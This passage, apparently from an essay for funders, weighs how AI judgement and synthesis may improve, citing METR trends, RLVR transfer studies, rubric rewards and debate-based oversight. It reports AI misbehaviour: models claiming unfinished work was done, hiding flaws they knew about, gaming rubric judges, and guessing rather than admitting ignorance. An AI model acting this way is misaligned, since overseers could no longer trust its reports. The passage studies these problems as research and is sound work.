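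Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date is difficult because web pages carry wrong dates and sites revise old articles without noting the changes. If the model uses a search tool, the tool needs the same cutoff. The model would also have less text to learn from than current models, so a forecasting method that works for it may not work for a stronger system.

The researchers also know how history turned out, so they might unconsciously prefer a method because it handles the pandemic well. Many five-year questions ending in 2020 would depend on the pandemic, so they wouldn't be independent. Using several models with cutoffs a few years apart would reduce this problem but cost correspondingly more.

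### Propose, run and keep the best

Code-scored research has faster feedback than even the quickest live forecast. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a good historical example of how it works. A researcher writes a starting program for some problem, along with a second program that scores any solution. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It gives a language model some of the best programs so far, with their scores.
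2. The model proposes changes to the code.
3. A computer runs the changed programs and scores them.
4. The system stores the promising ones for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution to the hexagon problem that Wei uses to illustrate easy verification. It packed eleven unit hexagons into a larger hexagon with sides of length 3.931, down from the previous best of 3.943.

The loop can succeed even when nearly all proposals are bad. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is an improvement and each takes ten seconds to test. A hundred machines can test 10,000 proposals in about 17 minutes and should find around ten improvements. If each test took three months, as it might for a teaching method in schools, the same success rate would be useless.

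Google had good reasons to pay for AlphaEvolve on its own. Besides applying it to mathematics, Google used it to improve how it schedules work across its data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide. A company that spends billions on computers would look for savings like these without a foundation's encouragement.

### How fast the companies are moving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks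 with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

If the length of tasks that general models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. If the trend lasts, a grantee who spends two years writing an agent for code-scored research will release it when general models can handle tasks about a hundred times as long as when the work began. The agent would have to offer something those models lack.

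Progress was slower where METR needed human judgement to score the work. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still found improvement on hard-to-score tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work without automatic checks.

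AI companies are using these abilities on their own research. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Code is only part of research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is meant to cover the rest. It samples about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorts them by how much of the work AI does. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% by August, where leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous.

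Claude also did the rating, and it might consistently overrate work by a model like itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities have recently been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

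Doubling the speed of progress would cut an 18-month lead over general models, like the conceptual tool's in the earlier example, to nine months, provided hard-to-verify work speeds up too.

### What a grant could still add

Charities seem well suited to fund tests of these systems, since companies have mixed motives when they test their own products, but testing is getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. If time horizons grow at METR's estimated rate, a model's horizon would go from 27 to 32 hours in about four weeks, so a funder could pay a great deal for a test that distinguishes strong models only briefly.

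Generating more ideas is a less promising use of a grant. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saves them almost seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. As AI speeds up the early stages of research, the delay moves to testing and checking. These figures are self-reported, and a longer list of hypotheses may just contain more bad ones. But a tool that suggests more hypotheses would do little for a laboratory that can't test the ones it has.

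When a program can test the output, a funder can use existing AI systems on problems that have no paying customer. For example, many economics journals require authors to share their data and code, so an AI agent could rerun a published paper's analysis, compare the results with the printed tables and report every number that doesn't match. As with the automatic check on p-values described earlier, this work would be easy to verify, but it would be hard to find anyone to pay for it.

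The same agent could then change some of the authors' choices, such as which years to include, and check whether the conclusion still holds. A program can calculate each result but can't determine which alternatives are reasonable, and an agent rewarded for overturning findings would soon learn to pick unreasonable ones. The grantee would therefore need economists to set the rules before the agent starts. Paying for their time may be a better use of the grant than building the agent, which a general-purpose model could soon replace.

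## Whether judgment and synthesis will improve without dedicated funding

General-purpose models may overtake specialised tools for judgement and synthesis, just as they may overtake agents built for research that code can score. If training on mathematics, code and forecasts also makes a model better at weighing evidence or separating two meanings of a word, companies will improve judgement and synthesis without aiming to. Researchers call it transfer when training on some tasks improves a model's performance on others it never practised.

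Stronger transfer would shorten a grantee's lead over general models. In the earlier example, the conceptual research tool needed a lead of about 10.7 months to match the forecasting tool's value. A grantee who can move the tool onto each new model may keep that lead longer.

### Reasons to expect transfer

Proving a theorem and reviewing conflicting studies of a country's birth rate both require keeping track of assumptions, noticing contradictions and abandoning approaches that fail. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an essay that mostly raises concerns about RLVR, accepts that this training helps models hold a long argument together, check its steps and combine findings from many papers.

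Past progress also gives some reason for optimism. The newsletter Philosophical Multicore points out that today's best AI systems are most impressive in areas where AI was almost useless five years ago. In 2021, for example, AI could write only short pieces of working code. The simplest extrapolation is that AI will keep gaining skills it lacks now, including strategic planning. But code can be tested automatically, so progress in coding is a poor guide to progress on tasks that lack such tests.

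People may also overlook progress on hard-to-verify work. An editor who accepts only literature reviews that deserve at least 8 out of 10 would reject reviews worth 3, 5 and 7 from three successive models. She might conclude that AI isn't improving, just before the next model passes. METR's November results fit this pattern. They showed gains on hard-to-score tasks, even though METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

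### What maths training does for conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly in *Where and What to Reward?*. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had little further training. They trained copies of it on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies got their rewards from an automatic check of the final answer, and others from a reward model, a type of AI judge trained on people's preferences between answers.

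| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many fields, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Open-ended chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

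The maths and code columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the conversation columns give the percentage of comparisons that the model won against a reference model.

Transfer between checkable tasks was strong, as the maths prompts raised the coding score by 24 points despite containing almost no programming. Transfer to conversation was weaker, with maths training producing 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. More checkable data didn't help, since a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

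Even these gains probably overstate how much the model's judgement improved. A base model has had little training in answering people, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give complete, orderly answers.

The conversation tests also favour the chat-trained model, because another AI model judged the answers and the training had rewarded what people prefer. Chat training made answers longer, but the chat-trained model still led on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8 for the maths-trained model). No experts in philosophy or strategy graded the answers, so an answer about how to regulate a new drug could win the comparison and still be bad policy.

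Companies already combine both kinds of training, because they want to sell models that are good at maths and pleasant to talk to. So funders can expect the models' advice to become clearer and seem more helpful without grants. Yin and colleagues' results don't show how much sounder the advice will be.

### Whether training narrows the range of ideas

Some researchers suspect that RLVR takes something away from a model as well. They often measure this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

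1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 16%, but given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its success rate on A to 90% and lowers its rate on B to zero. The average rises to 45%, but the model can no longer solve B, however many attempts it gets.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and in LLaMA-3.1-8B. On six maths benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because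 when the researchers read a base model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had rarely solved, they found a sound solution to 24. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, while copying a stronger model's solutions can teach it something new.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the decline happens but attribute it to excessive training. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256. It still pushes the model towards the solutions it already produces most often. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of maths problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3%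 to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Training only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. A wrong answer scored −1, so the model could learn from these problems by moving away from its mistakes. Ordinary training also enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also describes a modified training method whose advantage comes mostly from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve. Its evidence covers one family of models and two maths benchmarks.

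RLVR can also teach a model a skill it lacked. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a model working from images never solved mazes with two or more turns, even in 512 attempts, but solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes after training. The claim that RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable is therefore too strong.

It is unclear how much narrowing would harm conceptual work. A mathematician with an automatic checker needs only one correct proof in 256 attempts, but nobody will read 256 essays on consciousness to find the best one. For most users, the quality of a single attempt matters more, and RLVR improves that in maths. Variety matters when an expert reads ten proposed definitions hoping to find a new one, or when a ministry wants substantially different scenarios.

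#### Where variety disappears

Maths tests provide little evidence about how varied a model's answers are on questions with several defensible answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) covered 15 tasks, including stories and contested moral and political questions. The study used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy) after each stage of training. For every prompt, the researchers generated 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

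| Version of Olmo 3 | Change from imitating examples | Change from preference training | Change from RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7% | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Most of the loss came before RLVR, when the models imitated written examples or learned from preferences between answers. Switching off the Think model's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore the variety.

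This doesn't fully rule out RLVR as a cause of the lost variety. The examples for the Think version came from two other models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with RLVR, so RLVR may have influenced Think indirectly. RL-Zero may also have kept its variety because training changed it so little. Its versions answered 49–61% of a set of school maths problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

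Some of the loss of variety was also worthwhile. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models' stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories were much more alike. The loss is more worrying for contested questions. On one set of prompts about values, the Think model lost 78% of its variety. Its answers still often contradicted each other, which might reflect a real range of views or just incoherence.

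### When guessing pays

A scoring rule can also harm judgement by teaching a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so training favours the guess. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* links this incentive to OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the incentive remains wherever developers keep this scoring rule.

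Conceptual work often requires rejecting the question. For instance, the right response to "Why did Gödel prove that arithmetic is inconsistent?" is to say that he didn't. A model that has learned to always give an answer may invent an explanation.

Forecasting, by contrast, penalises overconfidence through worse Brier scores. It also requires weighing conflicting evidence from many sources. Of the tasks that a program can score, forecasting therefore looks like the most promising one for improving judgement more broadly. A useful experiment would test whether a model trained to forecast thousands of past elections and interest-rate decisions also gives better strategic advice.

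### Work that only looks finished

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He found that the models often stopped early on large or hard-to-check tasks, claimed to have finished and played down problems. They seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that no program could score.

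In one case he had AI systems build a set of questions that each needed several steps of reasoning, but the questions accidentally gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked if there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately. A literature review could fail in the same way if the model could recognise that a key study was weak but didn't mention it because nobody asked.

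Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor grading during training. If graders can't easily tell whether a hard task is complete, training rewards models for making their work look complete. He had some success having a second AI system review the work, but it was often too easily convinced. His best combination of instructions and reviews, which he had to adapt to each problem, fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a related danger in automated safety research, where training tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

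This is the experience of one researcher, who often ran the models unattended for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities, so the problems were probably more common for him than for most users. He expected other companies' models to behave similarly but had mainly used Anthropic's. Newer models have replaced the two he describes. METR's November results suggest that some of the weakness has faded, although models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

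Greenblatt expected rapid improvement. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much less common within a year, by April 2027, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. These forecasts allow for harder tasks as models improve, so a future model has to behave well on tasks near the limit of its ability. He thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts disagree, programs can't help and checking is hardly easier than doing the work, which are the tasks where a funder would most like to know whether to wait.

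### Skills that nobody can practise

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect weak transfer. Reed thinks AI systems that automate AI research could not quickly become superhuman at everything without leaving the laboratory, because AI becomes good at what it can practise, and for most tasks the data to practise on doesn't exist.

The internet contains a great deal of writing about negotiation but few complete records of what negotiators knew, tried and achieved. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. Reed compares negotiation to Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy advice. A model trained on that advice can write convincingly about the game without being able to win. More efficient learning wouldn't help if the relevant data is missing, and a simulation can't supply preferences that customers haven't yet revealed.

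Coding performance jumped after maths training, which is compelling evidence that gains from reinforcement learning can spread beyond the skills it targets, at least between two checkable subjects. Reed therefore goes too far when he says he has seen no such evidence. Within epistemic AI, his argument is strongest for strategic advice, where the important decisions happen in meetings and the results appear years later. It is weaker for philosophy, because philosophers do much of their work in text and their journals contain long records of arguments, objections and replies, although the field has no agreed verdict on who was right.

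AI companies' spending is another hint that transfer is limited. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points to a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for individual skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. A model that learned as people do wouldn't need separate training for each program, and Patel doubts such a model is close. But a company might pay for direct practice even when transfer is substantial, because direct practice works faster. The spending therefore suggests that transfer is incomplete, but it is weaker evidence that transfer is absent.

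Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, is more pessimistic. According to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, he thinks AI abilities lean towards short, easily checked tasks even more than human abilities do, and that models are worse at philosophy than people. He also worries that persuasive AI that is bad at philosophy could derail philosophical progress. The essay gives no measurements of this skew, although METR's result on philosophical arguments is consistent with it.

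### Whether markets will demand conceptual skill

Even if transfer is weak, companies might train conceptual skill directly because their customers need it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research made this case with an example from biology. According to some sources, nerve cells take about 1 millisecond to reabsorb certain chemical signals, while others put it at about 10. Repeating the measurements would only confirm both numbers. The commenter believed the shorter figure was really the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. To find such an error, someone has to ask whether an experiment measures what the researchers think it does. If ordinary science depends on this kind of thinking, companies that sell AI to drug developers will have to provide it.

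Carlsmith agreed that science needs a lot of conceptual thinking and that the market would reward it. But the proposed explanation of the two numbers isn't conceptual research by his definition, because a biologist can test it. Nobody can run a comparable test on a theory of consciousness or a scenario for the 2040s, and he expected the market to help less with those. The commenter doubted that the biology case was that easy, because a training method also has to reveal what a model has failed to notice.

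Demand from scientists could still help philosophers indirectly. A model that learns to spot doubtful measurements in biology may also learn to spot doubtful definitions in ethics. Carlsmith similarly hopes that AI systems can do a huge amount of the AI safety research that people can check with experiments and proofs, and that this research will help people automate the rest safely.

In an appendix to his April essay, Greenblatt considers how companies might make AI good enough to automate their own research, and what each route would do for safety research that is hard to check:

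| Route to better performance | Likely effect on hard-to-check safety research |
|---|---|
| Better data and grading for checkable tasks that matter to the company | Little improvement |
| Such strong results on easy measures that weak judgement elsewhere doesn't matter | No help |
| Methods that help people grade tasks on which they mostly agree | Improves some of it |
| General methods that carry good behaviour over to new tasks | Mostly or fully solves the problem, unless AI systems are deliberately deceiving their developers |

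He concludes that commercial incentives may help a lot but won't solve the problem. He is therefore less enthusiastic about charitable work on sloppiness in general, since companies will fix much of it for their own reasons. He suggests that people concerned about safety should concentrate on conceptual research and other work that is very hard to check, and should press companies to put more effort into reliability.

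His reasoning applies to synthesis too. Companies that sell research reports have a reason to remove invented citations, because customers can check them. They have less reason to make sure a report gives a neglected study its proper weight, because few customers would notice. A funder who wants better synthesis should therefore expect the checkable parts to improve first and look for grants that improve the weighing of evidence.

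### Comparing checkpoints

The most direct test would be to have experts grade conceptual work from the same model at different stages of training. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* proposes this and reports finding no existing evaluation of the kind. The essay suggests that an intermediate checkpoint might be better at philosophy than the finished model, and that companies should then develop a branch from that checkpoint and give safety researchers access to it.

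Olmo 3 would be a convenient model to start with, because anyone can download its checkpoints. Researchers could give the same questions to the checkpoints from just before and just after RLVR. Some questions should rest on a false premise, and others should have several defensible answers. Philosophers would grade the reasoning without knowing which checkpoint produced it.

The test would be affordable. Suppose the graders use a ten-point scale and the differences between paired answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. By the formula used earlier for forecasts, detecting an average difference of half a point takes

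7.84 × 2² / 0.5² ≈ 126 questions

Having two graders for each of the 252 answers would require 504 gradings, which would cost $25,200 at half an hour each and $100 an hour. The graders could also choose the best of ten answers to some questions. This would cost more, but it would show whether RLVR removes rare good ideas while improving the typical answer.

Comparing published checkpoints can't isolate the effect of maths, since the RLVR stage may mix several kinds of task. A more careful experiment would give copies of one checkpoint equal amounts of further training, each on a different task: maths, code, past forecasting questions, or open-ended chat with a reward model. If the philosophers' grades improved only for the chat copy, that would suggest that training on checkable tasks does little to improve judgement. If they also improved for the forecasting copy, grants for forecasting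 data could benefit judgement.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints in the diversity study have only 7 billion parameters, and transfer may work differently in the much larger models that companies sell. A philosopher might also find all of a small model's answers too poor to grade usefully. The companies probably keep intermediate checkpoints, at least to restart interrupted training, so they could run the test on their best models for little more than the cost of the graders. A funder could pay for the grading in return for access to the checkpoints and permission to publish the results.

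## Funding better ways to check judgment and synthesis

A grant can pay for a way to check tools instead of another tool. For example, it could fund the proposal to have philosophers grade a model's answers before and after RLVR. It could also fund experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth in hard-to-verify areas, which Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought lists among the projects most likely to stay useful. This work won't get done through extra computing power alone, and industry has less reason to do it than to build better general agents.

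### Scoring rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each with a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training signal. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a good reference answer. The model in training then writes 16 answers to the question, and an AI judge decides which criteria each one meets. The reward is

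total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

and training continues as it would with an automatic check. In a variant that worked better, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way and tested it on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which doctors wrote the scoring rubrics:

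| What the AI judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. Experts may therefore contribute more by writing excellent answers than by turning those answers into rubrics.

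HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it would not measure any quality that rubrics leave out. Rubric training still beat the unguided judge on a multiple-choice science test, which is somewhat reassuring, but the gain was 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) applied the method to research plans, which are closer to strategic advice. They had one model extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of several thousand published papers, then trained another to write plans that met the criteria. In an evaluation that took 225 hours, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the criteria. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only judge how promising they looked.

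Longer plans touch on more criteria, and in early experiments the plans kept getting longer until the researchers imposed a strict length limit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of problem in detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found two separate causes.

One problem is a careless judge. When a weak AI judge scored medical answers during training, the model learned to satisfy that particular judge. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the weak judge newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. Often the criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one. With a better judge doing the scoring, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

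The other cause is the rubric itself, and a better judge doesn't remove it. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions, while the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost almost as much for factual correctness and nearly three points for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. A model wrote these rubrics, but the pattern was similar with the doctors' rubrics in HealthBench, which put 76% of their weight on inclusion.

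In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the judges without the rubric were also AI models and may be biased toward short answers. But longer answers also contained more incorrect claims, so such a bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Some researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* tests its method by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger model, but admits that the stronger model "is not ground truth".

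### A rubric for conflicting studies

Suppose a ministry asks an AI system whether free school breakfasts raise test scores. Six studies exist. Four find a benefit and two find none, but the four favourable studies all analyse the same survey. A rubric for the system's report might look like this (the studies and weights are invented):

| Criterion | Weight | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all six studies | 4 | Compare with a list |
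| Gives each sample size and result correctly | 5 | Look them up |
| Cites sources that support its claims | 4 | Read the sources |
| Says which studies were randomised | 3 | Look it up |
| Mentions that four studies share a survey | 4 | Search the report, if the rubric's author knew about the survey |
| Gives each study the weight it deserves | None | Redo the synthesis |

Report A meets the first five criteria and scores 20 out of 20. It mentions the shared survey in a footnote, then counts the six studies as independent anyway. If a reader starts out undecided, and each favourable study doubles the odds that breakfasts help while each unfavourable one halves them, the result is

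2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 4, or odds of 4 to 1 (80%)

Report B leaves out one of the four overlapping studies and gets a sample size wrong, so it scores 11 out of 20. But it treats the studies that share a survey as a single piece of evidence:

2 × ½ × ½ = ½, or odds of 1 to 2 (33%)

The right answer may lie in between, since four teams working on one survey can still catch each other's mistakes. Counting their work as two studies would give 50%. Deciding how much weight to give their work is the most important part of the synthesis, but the rubric gives no marks for it.

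An expert could add a criterion such as "puts the probability below 60%". That would be easy to check, but it would make the expert's own synthesis the answer key, and it would work only for this question. Training on the criterion about the shared survey could also backfire, because a model might learn to mention overlapping data in every report without changing any conclusions.

Existing rubrics tend to focus on what graders can check. The guidelines for *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research reports, prioritize objective criteria, and about 40% of its criteria specify numbers, events or named documents. *RubricAtlas* (2026) draws its criteria from experts' reports and uses them to find missing analyses. Its score excludes the validity of arguments because its rules for judging validity need more testing.

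Rubrics can still expose some bad reasoning. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides 2,593 human-written criteria for 101 research tasks, including whether a report connects its sources or merely lists them. Even the best commercial systems met under 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed unstated context and reasoned poorly about what they had found. The project took over 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per task. At $100 an hour, that would be about $280,000, a plausible size for a grant. The people who wrote the criteria had strong scientific backgrounds but weren't specialists in each topic, so a funder who wanted specialists would probably pay more.

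### Experts' judgements and working notes

In their April essay for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want people to start collecting expert data now because this work happens at human speed.

One approach is to give several experts the same few hundred decisions, have each judge the options and explain why, and record where they disagree. Developers can train an AI judge on most of the cases and keep the rest to test it. The test measures agreement with the experts, so it can't reveal a mistake they share.

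Having experts correct an AI system's judgements can save money, but the experts may miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with an AI judge of teaching videos. Experts caught only 44% of the errors the researchers planted in its output and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct verdicts. Even when they noticed a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged. It is probably safer for experts to record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

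Researchers could also record their internal discussions, which would preserve the doubts and abandoned ideas that a published paper leaves out. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) proposes a test that uses such records. The evaluator takes the notes, drafts and code from a finished project, has an AI system continue from some point in the middle, and compares its work with a human baseline. This would show whether the system makes sensible choices partway through. But a different choice from the original team's isn't necessarily worse, and researchers who know they're being recorded may stop sharing half-formed ideas.

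### Judges who don't know the answer

Scalable oversight aims to help people judge AI work that they couldn't judge unaided. Testing a method requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the judge doesn't. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual design, called sandwiching. A non-expert uses the method to supervise a capable model, and an expert evaluates the result. A good method brings the non-expert's supervision close to the expert's.

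The best-known method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger flight. Each human judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

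Those judges did better than people with one adviser, but their 57.6% accuracy was not much above the 50% expected from guessing. They started below 50%, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs. Combining several judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the improvement there could easily have been due to chance (p = 1.0).

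Results with AI judges were mixed. In one set-up, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticised it. The criticism improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single criticism produced almost all of the improvement, so a funder could test a much cheaper procedure than a full debate.

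A judge can check the critic most easily when the task is a program or puzzle the judge can work through. Elasky and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to work that can't be checked automatically. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges solving short mystery stories remained open to bias whatever kind of evidence they relied on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that it is hard to usefully help people who know that an AI system is right most of the time.

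All these experiments have to use questions with known answers, and a method that works on those may fail on questions about consciousness or the 2040s. But a method that doesn't help people with the known questions is unlikely to help with the others, so the experiments are a good way to rule methods out.

### Scoring advice months later

Some advice becomes easier to judge with time. An evaluator can have a panel rate policy memos when they are written, seal the ratings, and ask other people a year later how well each memo held up. If the early ratings predict the later ones, developers can use early ratings in training, much as cancer researchers use surrogate endpoints in place of outcomes that take longer to measure.

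The method needs a lot of memos. Suppose 60% of the highly rated ones hold up, compared with 40% of the rest. By the standards used earlier to compare forecasting tools, an evaluator needs

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 94

memos in each group, or about 190 altogether. If one ministry commissions 20 a year, collecting them would take more than nine years, so several ministries would have to take part.

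People who rate the advice later will know what happened, and may mistake a lucky gamble for wisdom. Asking the adviser to include predictions that others can score helps a little, but a memo can contain accurate predictions and still omit the best option.

### Past-casting

Past-casting means asking a model with a strict historical cutoff about events after that date. To keep later text out of the training data, developers have to date each document. In the 2024 essay, Finnveden suggests looking for the document in old copies of the web, reading the page's metadata, or having a model guess, and then comparing the methods. The methods don't all have to be perfect. If a filter mistakes an old article for a new one, the model only loses a little training data. Mistaking a new article for an old one is worse, but if this happens because nothing in the article reveals its date, the article probably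 reveals little about later events.

Developers could also feed a model its training text in chronological order and save a copy at each date, which would produce a series of models with different cutoffs. Finnveden wants someone to try this on small models soon. No company will risk an expensive training run on this method without evidence that it does no harm, and the company has to decide before the run begins.

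Past-casting could test synthesis as well as forecasting. Suppose a large trial settled a disputed medical question in 2018. An evaluator could give a model with a 2015 cutoff the conflicting studies published by then and compare its conclusion with the trial's result. This would reward weighing the evidence correctly, which the rubric for school breakfasts did not capture. Bowkis and colleagues similarly suggest drawing difficult tasks with known outcomes from finished research projects. The evaluator would need many such questions, because a careless synthesis will sometimes be right by luck. The questions that later trials settle may also be easier than those that remain open.

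People can't forget the last ten years, so nobody can run the same experiment on human readers. Tests of how AI advice affects people's forecasts have to use live questions, and Finnveden argues this is a reason to start them early.

### Learning from medium-range forecasts

Finnveden's proposal for long-range questions connects several of these methods. He divides forecasts by how much feedback they provide:

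- **Tomorrow's news:** AI systems can write, answer and resolve huge numbers of questions, enough for a model to learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.
- **One to twelve months ahead:** There are fewer results, but enough to compare ways of reasoning. Researchers tell different systems to use different strategies, check that they really do, and see which ones forecast best.
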